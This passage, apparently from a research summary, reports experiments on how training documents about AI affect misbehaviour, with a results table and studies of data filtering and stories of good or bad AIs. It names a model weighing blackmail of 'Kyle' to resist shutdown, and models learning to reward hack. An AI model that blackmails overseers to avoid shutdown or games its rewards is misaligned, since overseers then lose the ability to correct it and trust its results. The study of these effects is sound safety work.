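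| Training text | Bad action chosen, scenarios with matching documents | Bad action chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of bad AIs had a small effect that didn't extend to new scenarios. The rise from 45% to 51% is also weak evidence that the model had learned to prefer the bad action, because guessing would give 50%. Filtering made a larger difference, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI encourages some misbehaviour. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including much that was unrelated to warnings.

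The documents about good AIs helped by far the most, and they often described the harmful option in detail before the AI rejected it. Mentioning a forbidden behaviour therefore seems much less dangerous than presenting it as what an AI does. Anthropic's advice data fits this. In one printed transcript, a model trained on that data listed blackmailing Kyle as its first option, worked through why that would be wrong, and chose to comply with the shutdown.

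Later safety training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. When Tice and colleagues added a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on examples of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because safety training can more easily correct behaviour that the model already represents clearly. But some ways of adding the bad examples later in training left a lasting increase in misbehaviour.

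Documents can also fail to change behaviour as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped this training would prevent broader misalignment when the model later learned to reward hack, but it didn't.

A test straight after training can miss what a model has learned from documents. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, then gave them ordinary helpfulness training, after which the models reasoned very little about reward. When they then trained the models in a setting that encouraged reward hacking, those that had seen documents in which Claude often reward hacks reasoned about reward much more than the others. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a related effect, in which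 documents link two behaviours to the same character and later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. The second behaviour can be a harmful one that the model had hardly shown before.
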